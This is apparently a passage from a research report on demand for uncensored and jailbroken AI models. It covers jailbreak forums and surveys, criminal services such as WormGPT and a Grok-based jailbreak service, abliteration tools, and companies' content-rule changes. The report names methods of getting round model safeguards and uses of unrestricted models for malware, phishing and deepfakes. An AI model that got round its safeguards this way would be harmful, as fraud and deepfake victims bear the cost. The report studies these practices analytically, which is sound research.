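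Many of the projects are mundane. Document-processing pipelines make up 16% of the 10a Labs total, the same share as security tools. A program that sorts thousands of files can stall when the model refuses to summarise one of them, which would be a good reason to choose a model that doesn't refuse. But many developers may have just used what was convenient. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of the projects, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its listing in Ollama's catalogue, where a single command installs it.

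New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the free program that made removing refusals automatic, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. People built more once uncensored models became easy to install, which suggests that inconvenience had been holding some of them back.

Few of these projects seem to have much of an audience. GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The 92 projects for sexual roleplay or stories averaged 3.7. Stars are a crude measure, since people may not want to be seen bookmarking a sexual chatbot, but most of these look like personal projects.

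Websites can reach more people. Lin and colleagues report that Muah.AI, one of several companies selling sexual roleplay on uncensored models, had over 14,000 active users according to its page on the chat service Discord. That is a substantial number for a small business but tiny next to ChatGPT's audience. They also cite reports that Muah.AI's users shared roleplay scenarios involving child sexual abuse, some of which the company has begun to remove. Of the 52 websites, 71% also offered ordinary or closed models such as GPT-4o, so some customers may have been using a model with its refusals intact.

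The models' descriptions suggest similar uses. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, 3,446 (30%) advertised sexual or otherwise explicit roleplay, and 413 (4%) advertised offensive hacking. These figures show what uploaders expected people to want, and many of the models are copies that inherited their descriptions.

### Use that leaves no record

These records don't include people who run uncensored models at home, except perhaps those who publish code on GitHub. They also leave out private code and models that companies run on their own servers.

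Unrecorded use probably differs from recorded use. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people most often run small models themselves, so small models could be losing share on OpenRouter while their total use grows. Most uncensored models are small. People who want to write something embarrassing or illegal also have the strongest reason to keep it on their own computers, and on OpenRouter they can decline to have their prompts classified. Usage records therefore probably understate the use of uncensored models more than that of ordinary ones, and may understate sexual and criminal uses most of all.

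The hidden use may still be small, since running a model at home takes a decent computer and some patience, and a hosted model is usually more capable. A survey could help measure it, because people can report use that no company records. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked respondents how often they use chatbots for roleplay, but the question covers every kind of chatbot. To measure link C, a survey would also have to ask which model people use, whether they run it themselves, and what they used before.

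## Jailbreak forums, paid unrestricted services and the reasons users give

Instead of downloading an uncensored model, some people try to avoid refusals by jailbreaking ChatGPT or another restricted service. Others pay for a service that advertises no restrictions. The time and money they spend are better evidence that refusals burden users than complaints are (link A). But of the two groups, only the paying customers may have moved to a different product (link C).

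### The size of the jailbreak forums

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and several websites during ChatGPT's first year. They classed 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, based mainly on how users had labelled them. Three reviewers sorted a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

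Few people wrote jailbreaks regularly. The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Shen and colleagues also identified 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people.

Many more people followed the subject. A Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. It had about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues described it, compared with 2.3 million in the main ChatGPT forum. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the forum had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025:

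229,000 ÷ 13,500 ≈ 17 times as many

ChatGPT's own audience also grew a lot in those two years, so the share of its users who joined the forum may have risen much less. Joining takes one click and doesn't mean that someone jailbreaks anything. In the 2023 data, only 183 accounts, about 1.4% of the membership, had posted a jailbreak there that the researchers could extract.

Membership can also understate interest. From September 2023, more than three quarters of newly shared jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts, where anyone can copy one without joining a group. PiunikaWeb reports that members displaced by the 2025 ban moved to Discord servers. X also announced terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. If public forums shrink from now on, their members may only have moved somewhere harder to count.

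### How many people try, and why

A survey gives a better idea of how common jailbreaking is among ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a broadly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults. In June and July 2024 they analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and whether the respondent had then tried to get the output anyway, because many people wouldn't recognise the term "jailbreak".

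About 58% said that no chatbot had ever refused them. Some 28% had tried to get around a refusal, half of them more than once. The second figure looks modest, but most of the others had never met a refusal. Among those who had, trying to get around it was the usual response:

231 people who tried ÷ 351 who had met a refusal ≈ 66%

This fits Kireyev's conversation logs, in which users often repeated a refused request.

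Grosse and Ebert's definition is broad enough to cover both people who reworded a question and people who copied an elaborate prompt from a forum. One respondent knew the chatbot had misunderstood the request, and another wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing. The survey therefore shows that people often try to get around refusals, but not that a quarter of regular users deliberately defeat safeguards against serious harm.

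Respondents could give more than one reason for trying. Of the 231, 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. The other 111, nearly half, didn't mention wanting specific information. This weakens the evidence for link A, because someone who treats a refusal as a puzzle isn't really burdened by it and might even be disappointed if refusals disappeared.

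In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) found similar motives among 28 enthusiasts they interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers first approached those most active in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. The group included researchers, software engineers, an artist and a cannabis farm's inventory manager. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about how companies would use the technology and wanted to show publicly that the safeguards were weak. Some enjoyed the attention on social media or hoped the hobby would lead to a job.

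Men seem to be over-represented among jailbreakers. Inie and colleagues' sample skewed male partly because only four of the 12 women and other non-male practitioners they approached agreed to an interview. But women were also under-represented in the British survey, making up 42% of regular chatbot users and only 26% of those who had tried to get around a refusal.

The interviews can't show how many jailbreakers mean harm, because Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their results openly and defined the activity partly by its lack of malice. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes.

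Some jailbreaking is professional work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study attacks on models, a practice known as red teaming. Some became interested in the field after seeing users post conversations in which they had got around safeguards. Others came to it through competitions or because they wanted to test whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. These researchers attack restricted models to improve them, so their jailbreaks are not evidence of demand for unrestricted ones.

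### Why people jailbreak instead of switching

Someone who jailbreaks a model keeps using the restricted product but has to work to get around its safeguards. Most of the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, and occasionally a whole day. Jailbreaks often stop working when developers update their models. When Shen and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks they tried worked less than a tenth of the time. Some of the most effective jailbreaks had lasted much longer, including one that had been online for over 240 days.

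An uncensored model has to be downloaded only once, and nobody can change it afterwards. People who still jailbreak ChatGPT probably value its quality more than they mind its restrictions. They are evidence for link A and against link C, because they dislike the safeguards but haven't left.

Other explanations are possible. For hobbyists, the effort is part of the fun, and people who copy a finished prompt make hardly any effort. Many users may not know that uncensored models exist, or may not have a computer that can run a good one. The early enthusiasts had few decent alternatives in the winter of 2022.

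Criminals provide better evidence of demand for unrestricted models, because they presumably care more about the output than the challenge of jailbreaking. ReliaQuest, a security company, reviewed discussions on dark-web forums and found that most criminals would rather exploit existing models than build their own, which they see as slower, more expensive and less reliable. Existing models include both jailbroken commercial models and uncensored open ones, so the finding doesn't show which kind criminals prefer.

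### Criminal services and their revenue

For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services that sold access to language models for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free projects with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people can host their own chatbots.

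In 2023 these products relied heavily on restricted models. Lin and colleagues recovered or inferred jailbreak prompts for 197 of the 198 free projects, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and one open model. Of the paid services, some used jailbreaks, one used an uncensored version of Llama 2, and others used older OpenAI models. Three of them stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

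The paid services cost up to $199 a month, though one sold 50 messages for $0.78. For comparison, a conventional piece of malware cost $399 on the same kind of forum. The best revenue figures are for WormGPT, one of the most notorious services. The researchers traced 84 payments to its two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total, or about $16,000 a month. A subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month at the time:

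$16,000 ÷ $20 = 800 subscriptions

WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal services, earned very little and had few customers compared with ChatGPT, which passed 100 million users within about two months of its launch. The 84 payments to WormGPT came from at most 84 buyers, and it is unclear what they bought. Lin and colleagues say the payments matched the seller's prices, but the 27 in Bitcoin averaged about $990 and the 57 in Ethereum about $27, while WormGPT's listed price was €109 a month. WormGPT may have had other addresses that the researchers didn't find.

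Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them, and other people reported the same with WormGPT. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos said in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often target would-be scammers with little technical skill. Revenue from such sales shows that people wanted an unrestricted service, but it doesn't show that they used one.

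The free projects seem to have attracted more people. On FlowGPT, the malicious ones averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary projects. This suggests considerable interest among the site's visitors, although many may have come specifically for jailbreaks, since FlowGPT was the largest source of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected.

By early 2026, many underground services offered subscriptions and private customer support, according to the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 considers the demand real but says many of the services are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. Security companies sell protection against these threats and so have some reason to emphasise them, but their investigations are also the main source of information on prices.

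| Service | Price | Model it runs on | Users or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €109 a month | Unknown | $28,325 in about two months |
| WormGPT 4 | From $220 for lifetime access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Luciferus (2026) | $35–75 a month on a forum, $22–47 on its own site | Possibly Qwen | Unknown |
| Kriminal (2026) | Free to $99 a month | Mainly xAI's Grok | 2,300 active users, by its own count |

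The sellers emphasise reliability. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Sophos's investigation of Luciferus. If a seller runs an uncensored model, no other company can block it as it could a jailbreak. The seller of Luciferus claims to have their own model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Using the cheapest subscription, the researchers asked for malware and got code, but they didn't check whether it worked. Unit 42, a team of security researchers quoted by CyberScoop, similarly contrasts WormGPT 4 with jailbreaks that are often free but unreliable.

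Kriminal also claims not to be a jailbreak of someone else's model, but Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security company ThreatDown found it to be a jailbreak of Grok. The website's code listed Grok as the main model, and the chatbot gave the same answer when the researchers asked it. The seller chose to jailbreak a restricted model even though uncensored ones are free, probably because of Grok's quality, though convenience may have mattered too.

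Judging by Kriminal's own figures, few of its customers seem to use it much. It claims an average of eight messages per active user and about 18,400 in total, a number ChatGPT handled in less than a second in 2025.

Criminals also have free substitutes, which probably limit what the sellers can earn, so low revenue is weak evidence of low use. A 2025 study of uncensored models by Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, and sharing scripts to help them.

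### Companies that sell unrestricted models openly

Sexual roleplay may be a larger business than crime. Lin and colleagues report that many of the 14,000 or more active users of Muah.AI pay $19.99 a month. If 14,000 people paid, the company would receive:

14,000 users × $19.99 ≈ $280,000 a month

This estimate of Muah.AI's monthly revenue is about 17 times WormGPT's, but the actual revenue may be much lower because not every user pays. Muah.AI is still a small business compared with ChatGPT. Even if only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users subscribed, they would outnumber Muah.AI's customers many times over.

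Venice.ai sells unrestricted models to a broader market. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes how the company commissioned a model from Eric Hartford, the creator of the Dolphin models. Hartford adapted an open Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Venice says the adapted model refuses only 2.2% of requests, but this figure isn't comparable with results from independent tests that used other questions.

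Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one intended for roleplay. The commissioned model's weights are public, and other people have uploaded 73 repackaged copies. Venice can't charge much more than the cost of running such a model, because a competitor could offer the same one for less. The low prices therefore don't mean that customers place little value on the lack of refusals.

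Venice's catalogue also makes it hard to tell why customers use the service. It offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some customers may never use the uncensored models, and others may switch between models depending on the task. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub, about 5% of those it counted, that use Venice's service or its commissioned model. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT. 10a Labs doesn't report how many customers Venice has or what they spend.

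Abliteration.ai sells security teams and other customers access to unrestricted models. A security team might pay for this because it may need to simulate an attack on its own systems, and an ordinary model may refuse to help.

### The case for uncensored models and the critics' answer

In a 2023 essay, Hartford argued that a single set of restrictions can't suit everyone, because users have different cultures and purposes, and that people should control the software they run on their own computers. His case is most persuasive when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. For example, the writer in the British survey who wanted a gory scene was not threatening anyone, and the model's developer had no special insight into what the book needed.

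Critics answer that the effects often reach other people. Owning a computer gives someone a claim to decide what they read on it, but not to decide what happens to the people they use it against. One of the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed drew the same distinction. The interviewee said of provoking a private chatbot into rudeness, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?", but thought it a real problem when someone tricked a social media bot into insulting other people. Other participants mentioned phone scams, automated hacking and personalised phishing.

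Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, describes a clear case, first reported by WIRED, of harm to people who had no say in the matter. Reddit users exchanged ways to make Google's and OpenAI's tools turn photographs of fully clothed women into revealing images, often without the women's consent. But the example also supports part of Hartford's argument, because both companies restrict their models and the restrictions failed.

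The weight of the critics' answer depends on how much a model adds to a user's abilities. When removing refusals barely improves a model's performance on security tasks, as in one test that Young cites, keeping the refusals does little to protect third parties. Refusals matter more for images, because almost anyone can make a convincing fake with a model that doesn't refuse, and few people could make one by hand.

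Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed the free program that automates abliteration. He told NPR, in the report on WYSU's site, that a "very small set of entities" determines what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI to a search engine and regards criminal use as unavoidable because AI is a tool. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

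But the same report describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It also describes a cybercrime forum where someone wanted help using AI to make scam calls and another member recommended Weidmann's program. Removing a model's refusals moves the decision about what it will answer from a few companies to whoever runs the model. The people who might be bombed or defrauded have no more influence over that person than they had over the companies.

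Critics acknowledge that unrestricted models have good uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions catching criminals and security research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggests that police could use the models to simulate terrorist attacks. A developer could give vetted professionals access to an unrestricted model and keep refusals in place for everyone else. That would serve these uses but wouldn't satisfy Weidmann, because the company would still decide who qualifies.

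The word "uncensored" also doesn't reliably indicate a maker's purpose. In July 2023, after press reports had described WormGPT as a tool for crime, its sellers protested, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" ("blackhat" means criminal hacking), as quoted by the cybercrime investigation site Krebs on Security (2023). Yet the service offered malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, according to Lin and colleagues' 2024 study.

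A company could address much of Hartford's objection by letting adults adjust a model's limits on fiction, language and sexual content. Weidmann's objection would remain even if the model refused very few requests, because the company would still be choosing the limits.

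## What users did when AI products tightened their content rules

When a company suddenly tightens its content rules, all its users face the new limits at about the same time. Their reaction is better evidence of whether restrictions drive people away (link C) than most usage records, in which the effects of price and restrictions are hard to separate. The company's response bears on link D, because the company may loosen the rules again to win users back.

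Four cases stand out. AI Dungeon tightened its content rules in 2021, Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Replika in 2023. Character.AI annoyed users with a filter for years before it ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. People use these products for stories, pictures, or company, and many want sexual content. They had more to lose from a filter than the average user of ChatGPT, where roleplay is rare.

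### AI Dungeon and the founding of NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude, a small company in Utah. The player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game gained more than a million players within about six weeks of its launch in late 2019, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a model OpenAI sold as a closed service. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI made most customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

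In April 2021 OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, saying that a new monitoring system had found players generating stories about sex with children. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, however, Latitude noticed the problem and approached OpenAI. OpenAI had more bargaining power because it was Latitude's only supplier of language models. Latitude says it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and fantasy violence. It feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

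Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players, and it worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*) that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged, and could then look through the player's other stories. Some players lost their accounts over text the game itself had written, because Latitude's training data and OpenAI's model both contained the kind of material that was banned.

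The players Wired and Vice interviewed accepted that Latitude had to moderate some content. They objected to the errors and, above all, to strangers reading their private fiction. Latitude promised to keep allowing sexual content about consenting adults, but some players expected the ban to spread.

Players also had other reasons to worry about privacy. According to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, someone had used a security flaw to get into the company's systems between 15 and 19 April. He later said the flaw had exposed every story in the game, and that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained sexually explicit words. In late May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI's work on detecting sexual content about children. It is therefore unclear how many players would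 have left over the filter alone.

Many players said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but Latitude published no figures. Utah Business reports that the game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, partly because angry players set out to lower it.

The best evidence that people left is the rise of NovelAI, a rival storytelling service that started within days of the filter and promised privacy and freedom from censorship. More than 6,000 people joined its Discord server before it had even an early test version. CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power, reported more than 10,000 subscribers and 40,000 registered users after about three months. Compared with the million people who had tried AI Dungeon, that is a small number:

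40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4%

But most of the million players had probably stopped by 2021. OpenAI's website listed just over 20,000 players a day for AI Dungeon. A rival's 10,000 paying customers is a large number by comparison, even if some of them had never played AI Dungeon.

NovelAI's customers also accepted a much weaker model. NovelAI first planned to use GPT-Neo but then ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. For these customers, avoiding the filter and the loss of privacy evidently mattered more than a large drop in ability. NovelAI also let them load their old stories, which made switching easier. However, the research group EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo only a month before the filter, so someone might well have founded a rival in 2021 whatever Latitude did.

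Latitude changed much of what players had complained about. It stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and later apologised. Under its current rules, described in *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban people for anything they do in unpublished single-player games. It still forbids sexual content about children, as OpenAI originally demanded, but it now tries to stop the model from writing such content and takes no action against the player's account.

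Latitude also replaced OpenAI with AI21 Labs as its main supplier. AI21's *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) says that OpenAI's rules against violence made it hard to run a game about quests and sword fights, and that OpenAI's models were expensive. AI21 eventually moved the game from a model with 178 billion weights to one with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster. This account is marketing, and it doesn't show how much each reason mattered. Still, OpenAI kept its rules and lost a customer whose game it had used to advertise GPT-3. This is roughly what Leike predicted for customers who can easily switch between APIs.

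Both AI Dungeon and NovelAI survived. Latitude said in an April 2026 press release that AI Dungeon has "millions of players", though this may include everyone who ever tried it. NovelAI added image generation and was producing about 4.8 million images a day by its third anniversary, according to its *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024).

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion, its model for generating images from written descriptions. For version 2.0, released on 24 November 2022, the company filtered nearly all sexual images out of the training data.

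The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to prevent images of child abuse. A model that has learned to draw both children and sex can combine them, and Stability AI couldn't supervise people who ran it on their own computers, so Mostaque thought one of the two had to be removed. Many users suspected that the company was really worried about lawsuits, especially from artists. Mostaque didn't answer when The Verge asked him about this for *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022).

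The release angered users for several reasons, and only one of them was the loss of sexual content.

| Complaint about 2.0 | Cause | What version 2.1 changed |
|---|---|---|
| It can't make sexual images | The filter on the training data | A looser filter, which still excluded adult content |
| It draws people badly | The same filter, which also discarded many harmless pictures of people | The looser filter, which improved anatomy and hands |
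| Artists' names and old prompts no longer work | A new text encoder | More training, after which many old prompts worked again |

Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, with one from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets. Mostaque explained, in remarks quoted by The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, that OpenAI's training data had included many celebrities and artists and LAION's did not. Users had often added the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, to their prompts to get more polished pictures. When this stopped working, many wrongly concluded that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the data. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, notes that many old tricks failed but that listing things to leave out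 of the picture worked very well. These users were complaining about losing skills they had spent months acquiring, and they would have complained even without any filter.

Other users objected to the filter itself. One called it censorship and said the choice should belong to the person using the model. Unstable Diffusion, a community devoted to sexual images, planned to raise money for models without such limits.

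Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 7 December 2022, 13 days after 2.0. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). According to the announcement, the new filter still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer harmless images. Few developers say so plainly that they loosened a restriction because of complaints, so this is good evidence for link D.

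The concession may have been larger than that suggests. LAION's classifier gives every image a probability of being unsafe. For 2.0, Stability AI discarded anything above 0.1, a threshold it called conservative in the model card. It then trained 2.1 further with the threshold at 0.98, which excludes only images the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. That would restore many ordinary pictures of people, but presumably also some nudity.

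Users who disliked version 2.0 had an unusually good substitute: they could keep using the previous version. They could also train the new model on whatever they missed. Mostaque encouraged this, comparing the model to a pizza base for people to top as they liked. The company was evidently willing to let others add sexual content as long as it did not supply it. Many hobbyists did stay with version 1.5, but its better-known prompts and artists' styles also gave them reasons to stay, so their choice is weak evidence of how much the filter alone mattered.

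### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

Replika is an app in which each user talks to an AI companion that they name and customise. *Replika your money or your wife* (GiovanH, 2023), a critical essay about the app's filtering of sexual conversations, reports that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their companion. Users noticed the filters in January 2023. On 12 February Kuyda announced that they were "here to stay" and necessary for safety.

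Earlier in February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The order may have hardened the company's position, but it can't have prompted the filtering, which had already begun. Kuyda also told Vice, according to TheGamer, that the company had considered stopping romantic use when it first noticed such use in 2018, and that it had never presented Replika as an app for sexual roleplay. TheGamer disputed the last claim.

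Many users reacted with grief. The moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned a list of suicide hotlines. TheGamer quotes a parent whose autistic daughter had always used the app with its filters on. The daughter noticed that her companion behaved differently, and she missed her friend so much that the parent took the app away. The update therefore seems to have changed the companions' personalities as well as restricted sexual conversation, and some of the anger was about the personality changes.

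*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, 2024), a Harvard Business School study, used the update as a natural experiment. After the update removed erotic roleplay, customers felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. This is strong evidence for link A, but it is unusual because these users felt they had lost someone, whereas a user refused by ChatGPT goes without an answer. The study measured how people felt about the app, which is a poor guide to how many stopped using it.

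Attachment to a companion can also keep people from leaving. AI Dungeon players could take their stories to NovelAI, but Replika users couldn't move their companion to another app, so switching meant giving up on it and starting again with a new one. Some may have kept paying in the hope that the company would reverse its decision.

In late March 2023, about six weeks after Kuyda's announcement, the company let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic roleplay. Kuyda acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt these users. People who joined later didn't get the option.

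This supports link D, but competition isn't the only possible explanation. Many of these customers had paid for a year in advance and could reasonably say they were no longer getting what they had bought. The company faced refund requests and terrible publicity whether or not anyone moved to a rival. The reversal didn't end its legal problems either. In 2025 the Italian authority fined it €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

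### Character.AI's filter and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. It has barred sexual content almost since its start in 2022, so there is no earlier period of unrestricted use to compare with. Users have petitioned against the filter and complained that it interrupts innocent scenes. Other services, including Janitor AI, allow sexual content.

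Character.AI nevertheless became one of the most popular chatbot services while keeping its ban on sexual roleplay. Users who most wanted it could go to a rival, and the filter may have made the service more acceptable to parents, app stores and advertisers. Character.AI's growth shows that a restricted product can thrive alongside unrestricted ones, but not whether it would have grown faster without the filter.

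Character.AI tightened its rules much further in late 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company acted after feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It was also facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers. The first, in October 2024, came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters.

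Minors can still make images, videos and stories with the characters. To identify minors, the company estimates users' ages, partly from the kinds of character they talk to, and also uses outside age-checking services. Some adults will presumably have to prove their age to keep chatting. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that restricting minors' chat access could also make it harder for advertisers to reach young people.

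This was far more drastic than a filter, since it removed the main product from a whole group of users. The company must have expected many teenagers to leave, and it went ahead anyway. The market-pressure claim is weakest when a product's users have less power over the company than the people who worry about the product. In this case, teenagers can complain and move to other apps, but their parents can sue and legislators can pass laws.

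### Which companies gave way

| Product | Who pushed for stricter rules | What users got back | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | OpenAI, its supplier | Private stories that nobody reads, and fewer false alarms | The ban on sexual content about children |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI's founder | A looser filter within two weeks | The exclusion of adult images |
| Replika | The company, under pressure from Italy | Erotic roleplay, for existing users | The limits on new users |
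| Character.AI | Regulators, safety experts and parents | Other features for minors | The end of open-ended chat for minors |

The quality of the substitutes explains little about which companies made concessions. Stable Diffusion users had a perfect substitute in the previous version, and Replika users had hardly any because they couldn't take their companions with them, yet both companies made concessions. Character.AI had well-known rivals and kept its ban on sexual content. Good substitutes may have made Stability AI move faster, but its concession was also the easiest to make, since it only had to change a threshold and train the model a little longer.

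Paying customers seem to matter more. Replika's romantic users were most of its subscribers, and AI Dungeon also relied on subscriptions. When nearly a third of the stories on a service are sexually explicit, its owner can't easily afford to lose the people who write them. ChatGPT is in a very different position, which is one reason for caution in applying these cases to OpenAI's plans for an adult mode or to xAI's Grok. Stable Diffusion fits this pattern less well because people could download it for free, although Stability AI also sold access through its website.

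The effect of company size is hard to assess. Latitude had only about 20 employees, and a small company may have less money to survive a user revolt. But Character.AI, which had a very large audience, also faced the most serious lawsuits, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of legal risk in these four cases.

Legal and reputational risk best explains what each company refused to restore. Latitude dropped the intrusive reviews but kept the ban on sexual stories about children. Stability AI loosened its filter without promising to bring back pornography, and Character.AI was strictest about minors. Angry users mostly won back things that had little to do with the danger the rules were meant to prevent, such as privacy and harmless pictures of people. Replika is the exception because it restored a feature it had called unsafe, though only for existing customers.

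This supports a narrower version of the market-pressure claim. User pressure can make a company correct a crude safeguard quickly, and sometimes drop one that mainly protects the users themselves. It seems much weaker when the safeguard protects children or other third parties, or when a supplier, court or regulator insists on it.

The evidence is weak even for the narrower claim, because none of these episodes had a control group. AI Dungeon's users faced a security flaw and staff reading their stories as well as the filter, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so users' reactions can't be attributed to the content restrictions alone. A company could test the effect of a rule by applying it to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half stayed. Companies routinely test new features this way, but they have little reason to publish the results.

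These episodes are also famous because users revolted. A company that tightens its rules without much protest gets no headlines, so famous cases exaggerate how often users rebel. One forgotten change came in 2020, when Latitude tested a filter in AI Dungeon that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". Wired mentions that players noticed and that Latitude dropped the filter, but it describes nothing like the uproar of the following year. A fairer study would use archived terms of service to list every change that restricted content, then check what happened to each product's audience over the next few months.

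## How large AI companies responded to demand for fewer restrictions

AI Dungeon and Replika depended on customers who wanted stories or companionship. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose chatbots to a much wider public and to businesses that may prefer a cautious one. If link D also holds for these companies, we would expect them to loosen the restrictions that users dislike, partly to compete for users.

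### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it first released in May 2024. The company took its biggest step towards fewer restrictions in February 2025, when it committed itself to "intellectual freedom" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and said its models could discuss any idea as long as they weren't causing significant harm. It encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, but the models still had to refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy. heise online's *Model Specs* reports that OpenAI had also recently removed the warnings it showed to users who raised sensitive topics.

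The same revision relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI called this a move away from "AI paternalism" and allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, quotes the company as saying that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version of the Model Spec. OpenAI said it was exploring how to offer erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

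OpenAI therefore gave user demand as a reason for loosening a restriction, which is good evidence for link D. It didn't say users were leaving, and users may not have been its only audience. The revision came about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and some of his allies had accused AI companies of political bias. In its announcement, OpenAI credited outside feedback, its own research and pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and didn't mention politicians or competitors.

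OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which limits users can change. Users and developers can override the company's defaults but not its hard rules, which mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. For example, a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever its instructions, but it should insult a user who asks for a roast, even though it is polite by default. It should also write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the idea. This answers part of Hartford's case for uncensored models by giving users more control over matters that mainly concern themselves, although OpenAI still decides which matters those are.

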